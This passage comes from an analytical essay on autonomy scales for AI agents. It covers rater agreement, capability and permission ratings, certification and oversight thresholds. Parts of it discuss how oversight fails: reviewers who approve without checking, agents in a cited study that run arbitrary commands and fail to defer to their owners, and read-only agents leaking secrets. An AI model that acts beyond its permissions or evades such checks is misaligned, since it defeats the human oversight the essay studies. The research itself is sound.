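Both people change 3 per cent of decisions, but only one is reviewing them. If better software made only three mistakes in 1,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer would change 0.3 per cent and could seem to be approving decisions without checking them. Requiring a minimum rate of changes would make this worse, because reviewers would have to change correct decisions to meet it. The figures on how often users interrupt Claude Code were similarly ambiguous.

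A company could measure reviewers' attention directly by mixing applications with known errors into their normal work and counting how many they catch. A reviewer who approves everything would catch none. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a wrong date of birth may still miss that the software undervalues foreign qualifications.

To find out how strongly people rely on a score, a lender could ask its staff to record a provisional decision on 200 low-scoring applications before they see the score, and a final decision afterwards. If they refused 60 per cent before seeing the scores and 95 per cent afterwards, the scores would have raised the refusal rate by 35 percentage points. This is much better evidence of reliance than the 95 per cent figure alone, which is the kind of evidence the CJEU had about German banks. However, the staff would know that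 the lender was studying their decisions, so they might think harder about these applications than about later ones.

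## Do people who apply the same scale reach the same level?

If two careful people give the same product different levels, its level depends partly on who rated it. Few researchers have measured how often this happens with autonomy scales by having several people rate the same systems independently. In the available studies, agreement was high when raters applied a fixed series of tests to short texts, and lower when they had to judge what real software could do.

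### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of products to which two raters gave the same level. It makes raters look better than they are, because two people who tossed coins to choose between two levels would still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned levels at random, using each level as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for three or more raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

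Suppose two raters classify 100 legal products as assistive or semi-autonomous, then classify another 100. They disagree about 30 products each time, and neither rater chooses "semi-autonomous" more often than the other.

| | Evenly mixed products | Mostly assistive products |
|---|---|---|
| Both say assistive | 35 | 65 |
| Both say semi-autonomous | 35 | 5 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 70% |
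| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.06 |

In the second sample, each rater calls 80 products assistive. By chance, they would both say "assistive" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "semi-autonomous" 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). That adds up to 68 per cent, so 70 per cent agreement is barely better than chance. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters found the boundary hard, or that most of the products were on one side of it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 test runs of AI agents. On one yes-or-no question they agreed 74 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.31 because both mostly answered yes.

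On a scale with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as less serious than one between levels 2 and 5. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. For *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which penalise large disagreements most heavily. Weighting makes sense for many purposes, but if a scale's main problem is the boundary between adjacent levels, it discounts the disagreements that matter most.

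### Rating agents from their source code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues had three researchers score ten applications on five attributes. The applications were built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. The researchers inspected the code without running it, which is cheaper and safer than testing a live agent.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
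|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible, but with a limit on interactions | No limit | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a container that protects the host machine | Can reach both the internet and the host machine | 0.60 |
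| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0.47 |
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code | 0.30 |

Overall kappa was 0.64, higher than the average of 0.54 for the five attributes, probably because typical scores differ so much between attributes. Most applications scored high on actions and none did on observability, so two scores drawn at random from the whole set would match less often than two drawn from a single attribute.

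The raters had trouble rating actions because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, so AutoGen's settings don't show everything an application can do. On observability, they found it hard to separate logs that help a developer find bugs from information that lets a user follow what the agent is doing. An application's environment was sometimes unclear because an agent with restricted access might still reach other systems through their APIs.

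The low kappa for actions may overstate how much the raters disagreed. In the final scores, which the three researchers settled by consensus, eight of the ten applications were in the highest class for actions and two were in the middle. If the individual scores had a similar spread, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that pairs of raters agreed in about 78 per cent of comparisons. The same calculation for orchestration, where the scores were more varied, gives about 80 per cent. The raters may therefore have agreed about equally often on actions and orchestration, even though these attributes had the lowest and highest kappas. With only ten applications, changing one score could also move the kappa for actions by 0.1 or more.

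Some consensus scores are puzzling. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which one sub-agent consults a person and the others don't. Under their coding guide, such mixed cases belong in the middle class, but the raters put Dream Team in the highest class for human involvement and GraphRAG in the lowest. They may have had a good reason, since the person can be a fallback in one design and the main source of input in another. But someone with only the coding guide would probably have given both applications the same score.

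Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest the answer might depend on the kind of action that comes before each approval. AutoGen's strictest setting requires human input after every step, and a step can be large or small. Both agents could have that setting. Every rater would then put them in the lowest class, even though one user would be supervising far more closely than the other.

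### Tests in a fixed order

Raters may agree more if they have to ask the same questions in the same order. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, used this method to classify what 448 developers at Microsoft said about AI in their work. The developers described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers divided the answers into 1,535 statements about particular tasks and gave each one the highest level of autonomy that the developer would accept, stopping at the first description that fitted:

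1. The developer refuses all AI for the task (level 1).
2. The developer refuses AI in general but allows suggestions in limited cases (level 1–2).
3. AI only makes suggestions (level 2).
4. AI produces something that the developer then extends (level 2–3).
5. AI needs approval before an action goes ahead (level 3).
6. AI acts, and the developer mentions neither approval nor a veto (level 3–4).
7. AI acts by default, but the developer can veto the result (level 4).
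8. AI acts while the developer only monitors it (level 4–5).
9. AI acts without human control (level 5).

The order of the tests matters when a statement fits more than one description. One developer was happy for AI to take over code review, but only with mandatory human review afterwards. "Take over" suggests level 4 or 5, but the test for approval comes first, so the statement belongs at level 3. Raters who follow a fixed order resolve such conflicts in the same way, by choosing the level with less autonomy.

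Three language models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, applied the tests independently, and a label was accepted if at least two of them chose it. Two researchers then classified the answers of 67 developers by hand. One of the researchers had not helped develop the tests, as a check that other people could apply them. Agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.94 between the two researchers, and 0.95 and 0.92 between each researcher and the models' majority vote.

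These figures are excellent, but they don't show that the tests would work as well on products. A rater who reads "I want to approve every change" doesn't have to check whether the developer reads the changes. Cihon's raters had to work out what software could do from its code, and their kappa gave no partial credit for near misses. The figures also don't include how often the three models disagreed before the vote.

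Labels between two levels are a sensible compromise because raters don't have to force a doubtful statement into one level. Choudhuri and colleagues used them for about 8 per cent of the statements. In their summary, they counted each of these at the lower level and found that 74 per cent of all statements were at level 3 or below. If all the doubtful statements had been between levels 3 and 4 and been counted at level 4, the share would still have been about 66 per cent. Most developers in the sample would therefore keep the power of approval however the doubtful statements were counted.

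Only some of these statements are borderline cases. A developer who writes "AI should generate the tests" gets a 3–4 because she doesn't mention approval, but she may have a firm view about it that one more question would have revealed. Another developer, who wants AI to write a first draft for her to extend, has given a fuller answer, and it is still unclear whether AI would be advising her or doing the work.

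### Products that receive a range

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 prominent agents by the user roles that Feng and his co-authors had defined in an earlier paper. Most of the agents received a range of levels rather than a single one. Misunderstanding of the scale is unlikely to be the reason, since Feng worked on both papers.

| Product | Level | Why |
|---|---|---|
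| Claude Code | 1–4 | It resembles a simple chatbot in planning mode, but takes many steps alone when the user turns on automatic approval |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 | It can act on websites, but needs approval for sensitive steps such as paying |
| Perplexity Comet, a browser | 4–5 | Once it starts a task, the user has little opportunity to intervene |
| HubSpot Breeze, a builder of business agents | 1–3 in design, 5 in use | An employee sets up the agent, which then runs when something triggers it |

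For Claude Code, the range reflects settings that the user can change, so any single level would be wrong for some users. Feng and his co-authors rated OpenAI's Operator at level 2, which is only the bottom of the range for its successor, ChatGPT Agent. The newer product can do more, but the ratings may also differ because one covers a typical use of Operator and the other covers every use of ChatGPT Agent.

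The two levels for business agents describe different activities. An employee who builds an agent on HubSpot's platform fills in templates, chooses the agent's tools and decides which actions need approval. The platform may offer suggestions, but the employee is in charge. A new email or a database change can later start the finished agent, which may complete the job with no one watching, though the employee's decisions still limit what it does. Two raters can therefore be four levels apart and both be right, if one looks at the person designing the agent and the other looks at the agent at work.

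The Index can't show how often independent raters would choose the same range. Each expert was responsible for certain kinds of information, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries (under 3 per cent) and resolved them by discussion. But the entries include such things as the product's name and price, and only 30 are autonomy levels, so the 37 discrepancies could include every level. A reviewer who has seen the first answer may also be less likely to disagree than someone rating independently.

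A company that uses the scale to assess risk may need to choose one level from the range. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, ask users to select their own agent's level. Level 5 automatically makes an agent high-risk, which can mean board approval and outside validation. Level 4 at most moves a borderline agent from low risk to medium. A company with a browser agent at "4–5" therefore has a reason to select 4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users' interpretations will vary, but their framework limits the effect of this by also scoring twelve other aspects of risk, such as whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. A high score on any one of them makes the agent high-risk. In all seven of their worked examples, the twelve scores alone would have produced the same risk tier.

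### The same agents on two scales

Ratings of one system on different scales are even harder to compare. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, extends the levels for cars to AI systems in general:

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | A factory arm that repeats fixed movements |
| 1 | Supports a person's actions | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
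| 2 | Acts alone on well-defined subtasks | A robot vacuum cleaner that needs help with new obstacles |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Acts alone within constraints, though a person can override it | A warehouse robot inside a fenced site |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | A system that runs a farm without supervision |

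*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) applied this scale to agents that could send email, manage files and run any command on their own virtual machines. It rated them at level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. Mirsky co-wrote the paper, so the rating probably reflects what she meant by the levels.

The answer is less definite with Feng's roles. People started most of the agents' actions and gave most of the high-level direction, and the researchers sometimes fixed problems themselves. That makes the user roughly a collaborator, which is level 2. But the agents also answered routine emails on their own and asked their owners about unusual or suspicious ones, which is closer to level 3 or 4. They could wake up every 30 minutes to look for work, although this feature often failed and they rarely used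 it to pursue goals independently. Level 5 would be wrong because the owners could redirect them at any time. A fair rating would be 2 to 4, and 2 best describes how people mostly used them.

Both scales place the agents at level 2, but for different reasons, so a change in the agents could put them at different levels on the two scales. If the developers removed every request for help, the agents would rise on Feng's scale, which measures how little the design involves the user. They would stay at level 2 on Mirsky's, because they would be no better at recognising their limits. If the agents instead learned to hand over difficult tasks at the right moment, they would rise to level 3 on Mirsky's scale and might not move on Feng's.

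Raters would also have to agree on when the right moment is. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same written guidance to mark where someone should have intervened in a sequence of 56 agent actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Kappa for the three pairs of raters was 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18. One short sequence can't establish how often people disagree, but it suggests that Mirsky's level 3 would be hard to apply to agents. It may be easier to apply in surgery, where surgeons would probably agree that unexpected bleeding is a reason to call a surgeon.

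Her own paper includes a borderline case between levels 1 and 2. The grammar checker in her definition of level 1 changes nothing without the user's approval. She later says that modern grammar checkers often correct errors without asking, but keeps them at level 1. One could defend this because the user can undo a correction, but that doesn't clearly distinguish a grammar checker from a robot vacuum cleaner, which its owner can switch off.

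The names of levels can mislead someone who moves between scales. Lassiter and Bent describe a scale by Morris and colleagues on which AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. On Feng's scale, the collaborator is at level 2 and the consultant at level 3, because the names describe the user's role instead of the AI's.

People using nearly the same scale can still put the same surgical robot at different levels. *Surgery 4.0* puts robots that cut bone at level 4 because they do the cutting themselves, under a surgeon's supervision, once the surgeon has approved the plan. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reserves level 4 for systems that perform complete procedures with minimal human intervention, and puts robots that do whole tasks under a surgeon's oversight at level 3. Preparing the bone is one task within a joint replacement, so those definitions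 would put the same robot at level 3, based on the same facts about it.

### How drivers understand the SAE levels

The levels for cars have sharper boundaries than any of these scales, but drivers still misunderstand them. Kim and colleagues report that consumers found only levels 0 and 5 clear in research published by Seppelt and colleagues in 2019. Seppelt's team also tested other names for the levels. People understood "assistive driving" better than "driver assistance", but the team found no ideal names for levels 2, 3 and 4.

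A product's name can affect drivers more than its level does. Harms and colleagues found in 2021 that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name included "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist" or "assistant". In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey published in 2019, 48 per cent of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most 33 per cent for each of four other systems. All five systems were at level 2, and the drivers were told only the systems' names.

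These studies don't measure inter-rater agreement. Two engineers who know a car's design could agree that it is level 2, while its owner thinks level 2 means the car can drive itself. Clearer rules for engineers would not correct the owner's mistake, though a better product name or a warning in the car might.

Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Parker and colleagues that inconsistent descriptions of automation can prevent even researchers from working out which level a study used. Better descriptions would solve that problem, but experts may still disagree about levels 4 and 5, because the definition of level 5 is vague about where the car must be able to drive.

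### Agreeing on a poor criterion

Raters could reach a kappa of 1 by putting every product with an "approve" button in the assistive level, but they would all miss that nobody was supervising the email agent whose employee approves replies without reading them. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about education research, where observers can consistently agree on which pupils are engaged but all overlook the quiet ones. Training raters together can make this worse, because they may learn the same mistake.

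Ratings with a low kappa can still be useful. The raters may have been careless, lacked information or disagreed about what the level means, and each problem has a different remedy. A standards body could ask the same people to rate some products again a month later without seeing their earlier answers. If they contradicted themselves, the cause would probably be carelessness or vague instructions. If each rater was consistent but the raters disagreed with each other, the body could give them all the same missing facts, such as how often a solicitor changes the drafts a product writes. Any disagreement that remained would probably be about the boundary between levels.

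To find out whether the criterion is useful, the body would have to compare the levels with something users care about. Suppose raters nearly always agree on which legal products are semi-autonomous and which are domain-autonomous, and a law firm wants to know how much of its lawyers' time each kind will take. If lawyers spend as long correcting the work of domain-autonomous products as that of semi-autonomous ones, the level won't help the firm choose between them.

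## Would something other than a single scale avoid the problem?

A law firm that cares about its lawyers' time could ignore levels and ask each vendor how many minutes of correction a typical document needs. Most people who act on a level care about one or two properties like this. Researchers' proposals include rating such properties on separate scales, having an outsider certify the level, and giving up levels altogether. A legislator could also keep only the few boundaries that have legal or safety consequences.

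### Capability and permission

The bank's coding agent ranked above its backup script on capability but below it on permission. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each property its own five-level scale in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They designed the scales for internal reviews of AI projects at ExxonMobil, where they work.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
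| 1 | Returns a result when called | Does one small task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Helps people make decisions | Advises, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plans and completes tasks that people define | Acts under supervision |
| 4 | Works out its own steps towards a goal | Pursues a goal without anyone supervising the steps |
| 5 | Could run an entire operation | Makes and carries out decisions within a policy |

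Reviewers first rate an agent's capability, which limits its permission level, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. They then choose a lower permission level if the risk is unacceptable. A project that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

One ExxonMobil agent finds gaps in drilling sensor data, diagnoses the cause and starts jobs to fill them. Its sub-agents are each at C3, but the whole system is at C4 because it chains their work to reach a goal. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. If managers became more cautious, they could move it to A2 and have employees run the jobs, without reassessing what the software can do.

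Both scales still have unclear boundaries. Zheng and colleagues admit that perception shades into reasoning at the bottom of the capability scale. At A3, an action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or have some other safeguard that limits the harm. They justify A3 for the data agent partly by saying that its repairs are reversible, but they also warn of "silent data-quality regressions". Nobody can reverse an error before noticing it, and by then the repair may no longer be reversible because other teams have used the data.

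The ceiling can also be too strict. The backup script would be at C1 if the scale covered it, so it would be limited to A1, and someone would have to start it every night. A ceiling makes sense for an agent that may meet situations it can't handle, but a program that only copies files rarely meets one.

### Approval and reach

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use Feng's five user roles to rate autonomy and add a separate scale for agency, which they define as what a system can perceive and affect:

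1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It can use safe internal tools.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment.

An agent that scans new laws all day and posts summaries on an internal dashboard has high autonomy and low agency. The email agents that Shapira and colleagues studied were only at level 2 for autonomy on Mirsky's scale, but they could run any command on their machines, which would put them at level 5 for agency.

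Designers can set the two properties separately, but Safin and Balta argue that the less often a person can correct an agent, the less it should be able to change. A designer can lower a system's agency by having it write drafts that someone else commits, or by building a tool that always rejects certain requests from the model.

Their main example is an agent for a public body. It reads incoming documents, decides which department should handle each one, and emails that department a summary. If its confidence in the choice of department is high, it sends the email without approval. Otherwise an expert reviews the document first. The table shows this agent's ratings on all four scales. Safin and Balta gave the autonomy rating and chose level 4 for agency, while the capability and permission ratings come from applying ExxonMobil's definitions to their description.

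| Property | Level | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | C3 | Whether coordinating sub-agents in a set workflow counts as working towards a goal |
| Permission | A3 or A4 | Whether a misdirected email is reversible |
| Autonomy | 5, or 4 for uncertain documents | How confident the software must be |
| Agency | 4 or 5 | Whether a misdirected email is cheap to undo |

Safin and Balta treat the emails as reversible because the people who receive them can spot mistakes. That is reasonable for a parking complaint that reaches the wrong office, but if a medical record is sent to the wrong person and read, the disclosure can't be undone. Their reasoning also conflicts with their own definition, which makes reversibility a property of the action, separate from human oversight. The question matters more under ExxonMobil's rules, because if the emails are irreversible and the recipients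 don't count as a safeguard, the agent needs A4, which a C3 system can't have.

Separate scales also add boundaries. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) proposes eight five-level scales, each with four boundaries, which makes 32 boundaries and 390,625 possible profiles. The extra detail can still be worth having. Several participants in that research described problems that arise when AI has a lot of authority but nobody can trace its work. Averaging the scores for authority and traceability would hide this combination.

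Some of the new boundaries are also much easier to check than the old ones. An administrator can separate levels 3 and 4 for agency by looking up whether the agent's account has permission to change anything. This check doesn't depend on anyone's idea of autonomy, though it isn't perfect, since an agent with read-only access can still leak a secret in a search query.

### Certificates

Someone has to verify the ratings, whether there is one scale or eight. Feng and colleagues would give this job to the outside bodies that issue the autonomy certificates they propose. These could be government agencies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, or companies. The developer would present its evidence as an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent never behaves above a certain level.

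Feng and his co-authors suggest measuring the level with an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI is available to help. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is at level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, *T*. If it falls short, the helper gives approvals, which corresponds to level 4, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 85 per cent of tasks alone and 93 per cent with approvals. It is at level 5 if *T* is 80 per cent and at level 4 if *T* is 90 per cent, so the boundary depends on the *T* the certifier chooses.

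The test also measures the wrong thing for a certificate, because it finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, while the certificate is supposed to state the most the agent will do without help. An incompetent agent that never asks for approval would fail alone and get a lower autonomy rating once the helper stepped in. Its certificate would then reassure customers even though the agent acts alone and makes mistakes. Feng and his co-authors offer the procedure only as a sketch, and a certifier could improve it by recording what the agent does without permission, even when it fails the task.

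A certificate could lapse if the developer changed the agent's model or prompts, gave it a tool for editing databases or moved it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The certifier could review minor updates faster, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor, and a small change to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour more than a new tool does.

*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, ties the level to results instead. An agent earns each level for a particular class of tasks by meeting targets in tests, and loses it automatically if a measure passes its limit in later tests or real use, as might happen after a model upgrade. The developer then faces no penalty for harmless changes, but a harmful one can do damage before it shows up in the measurements. A certifier could combine the two methods by suspending a level after any change to the model until the agent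 passes the tests again.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes certificates that a platform would keep checking against live data, but it leaves open how an agent should behave while its certificate is suspended. Stopping at once may be the worst choice when the agent is halfway through a job, for example if it has cancelled a customer's old insurance but not yet bought the new policy.

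Companies can already get certificates for AI agents, but these cover safeguards rather than the level of autonomy. One is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, it requires simulated attacks every quarter and a review of legal, technical and operational controls every year. Most assessments take four to eight weeks, and a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, such as those that make the most decisions alone. A developer that changed its agent every month couldn't have each version assessed this way.

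Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American accountants' body has partnered with the same company on a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that new certifications begin as claims and have to earn their credibility. An autonomy certificate would have to do the same, starting with less agreement on what to test.

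### The case for dropping levels

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels are worth certifying. They wrote their 2018 paper in reply to David Kaber, an engineer who wanted to refine levels of automation. Both sides were mainly concerned with whether designers could use a system's level to predict how well its operators would perform, as researchers had hoped.

The main evidence was a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 studies. More automation improved people's performance and reduced their workload when it worked, but when it failed, people with more automation did worse and were less aware of what was going on. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

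Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students. The table shows how routine performance in those four changed as automation increased. Kendall's tau is 1 if performance improved at every step, −1 if it got worse at every step and 0 if there was no trend.

| Participants | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Military personnel doing tasks outside their expertise | −0.82 |
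| Military personnel in futuristic scenarios | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 |

Four studies with such different results are a poor basis for predicting how a power-station crew will perform, and equally poor evidence that levels have no effect. These figures are based on ranks, and two results get different ranks only if the difference between them is statistically significant, so a study too small to detect an effect would also score 0. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about this ranking method.

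They later published a study in which licensed nuclear operators ran a simulated plant with four degrees of automation. More automation improved the operators' awareness, contrary to the lumberjack effect. In 2020 Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, agreed that the meta-analysis lacked real operators but disputed the new study. Their first objection was that valves in the plant failed but the automation helping the operators never did, so the study didn't test what happens when automation fails. They also objected that it had only eight crews in each condition, and that it measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The first objection seems enough to rule out treating the study as a refutation. Wickens and colleagues still consider it an open question whether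 the effect occurs in complex real work.

Kaber accepted that results from individual experiments conflict. He argued for keeping levels anyway because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers, according to Jamieson and Skraaning. They reply that a model that predicts badly isn't handy for safety-critical work, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust it. They also mention a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody did.

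Kaber proposed making the levels more detailed. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes his version of level 3 for cars, which gives the driver more to do than SAE International's, including monitoring the surroundings and the system. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) recommends simple levels for the first concept of a system and more detailed ones, with predicted effects on users, for the detailed design. Once there is a prototype to test, designers would use other methods. This modest role for levels leaves less to argue about, but detailed levels would still need data on how people perform at each one, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers will ever collect enough.

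Their criticism matters less when a level only assigns a duty. A driver can have a legal duty to watch the road whether or not the level predicts how well she will do it. But a regulator that exempts level 2 cars from review because it assumes attentive drivers will keep them safe is making a prediction. Testing that prediction would require another cut-off, such as 99 per cent of drivers taking over within a set time, but this one would concern something the regulator wants to know.

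### Boundaries with one purpose

A legislator could apply this idea more widely by deciding which consequences matter and drawing a separate boundary for each. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this when it asks whether a car can travel safely without anyone watching. For a service like Garfield, three such boundaries might be:

| Decision | Possible boundary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Must a solicitor read a document before it goes out? | Whether it starts or changes a court case | Type of document |
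| May the firm advertise that no lawyer is involved? | Whether a lawyer reads or edits any client's documents | Staff records |
| Who pays for a missed deadline? | Who had agreed to check the date | Contract |

People who disagree about whether Garfield is semi-autonomous could agree on all three answers. But buyers lose a simple label for comparing products, and vendors have more rules to follow. The rules may also conflict, as laws on automated hiring do when one covers a recruiter's use of a score and another doesn't.

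Each of these boundaries is still a cut-off, and no amount of detail avoids that. If a rule sorts profiles of eight scores into "allowed" and "forbidden", and the scores can change in tiny steps, some nearly identical profiles will end up in different groups.

It doesn't follow that every cut-off is equally hard to defend. Suppose a company wants to know when a person should approve an agent's payments. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *d* the chance that the person catches the mistake, and *c* the cost of checking. If a wrong payment loses the whole amount, checking is worthwhile for payments above

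*L* = *c* / (*p* × *d*)

If one payment in 200 is wrong, the person catches 80 per cent of mistakes and each check costs £2, the limit is £500. For a payment of £510, the check saves £2.04 on average, so skipping it costs the company only 4 pence more than making it. The sorites argument still applies, but it hardly matters which side of the limit a nearby payment falls on, because checking and not checking cost almost the same.

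People can still dispute the inputs. If one payment in 100 is wrong, the limit falls to £250. If the employee approves almost everything without reading it and catches only 8 per cent of mistakes, the limit rises to £5,000, which is a reason to improve the checking before relying on it. The company can settle these disputes by examining past payments. It can't calculate where "semi-autonomous" begins this way, because the label doesn't correspond to any one cost.

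The calculation is less reassuring when a mistake could kill someone or when nobody knows the error rate. A regulator can then look for a property with few intermediate cases, such as whether an agent has any access to a hospital's drug pumps. Some consequences can also vary gradually. An insurer could raise its premium slightly for each extra pound an agent can spend, with no jump at £500. But a driver's duty to watch the road can't be gradual, so the law needs a definite boundary there.

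Narrow boundaries would make a certifier's job easier too. To certify that an agent operates at level 3 and no higher, the certifier would have to retest the agent's behaviour after every significant change. To certify a £500 limit, the certifier could check that the company's payment system rejects any larger payment and adds up payments to the same recipient, so that the agent can't split a bill. The developer could then replace the model without affecting the certificate, because the payment system would enforce the limit whatever the new model did.
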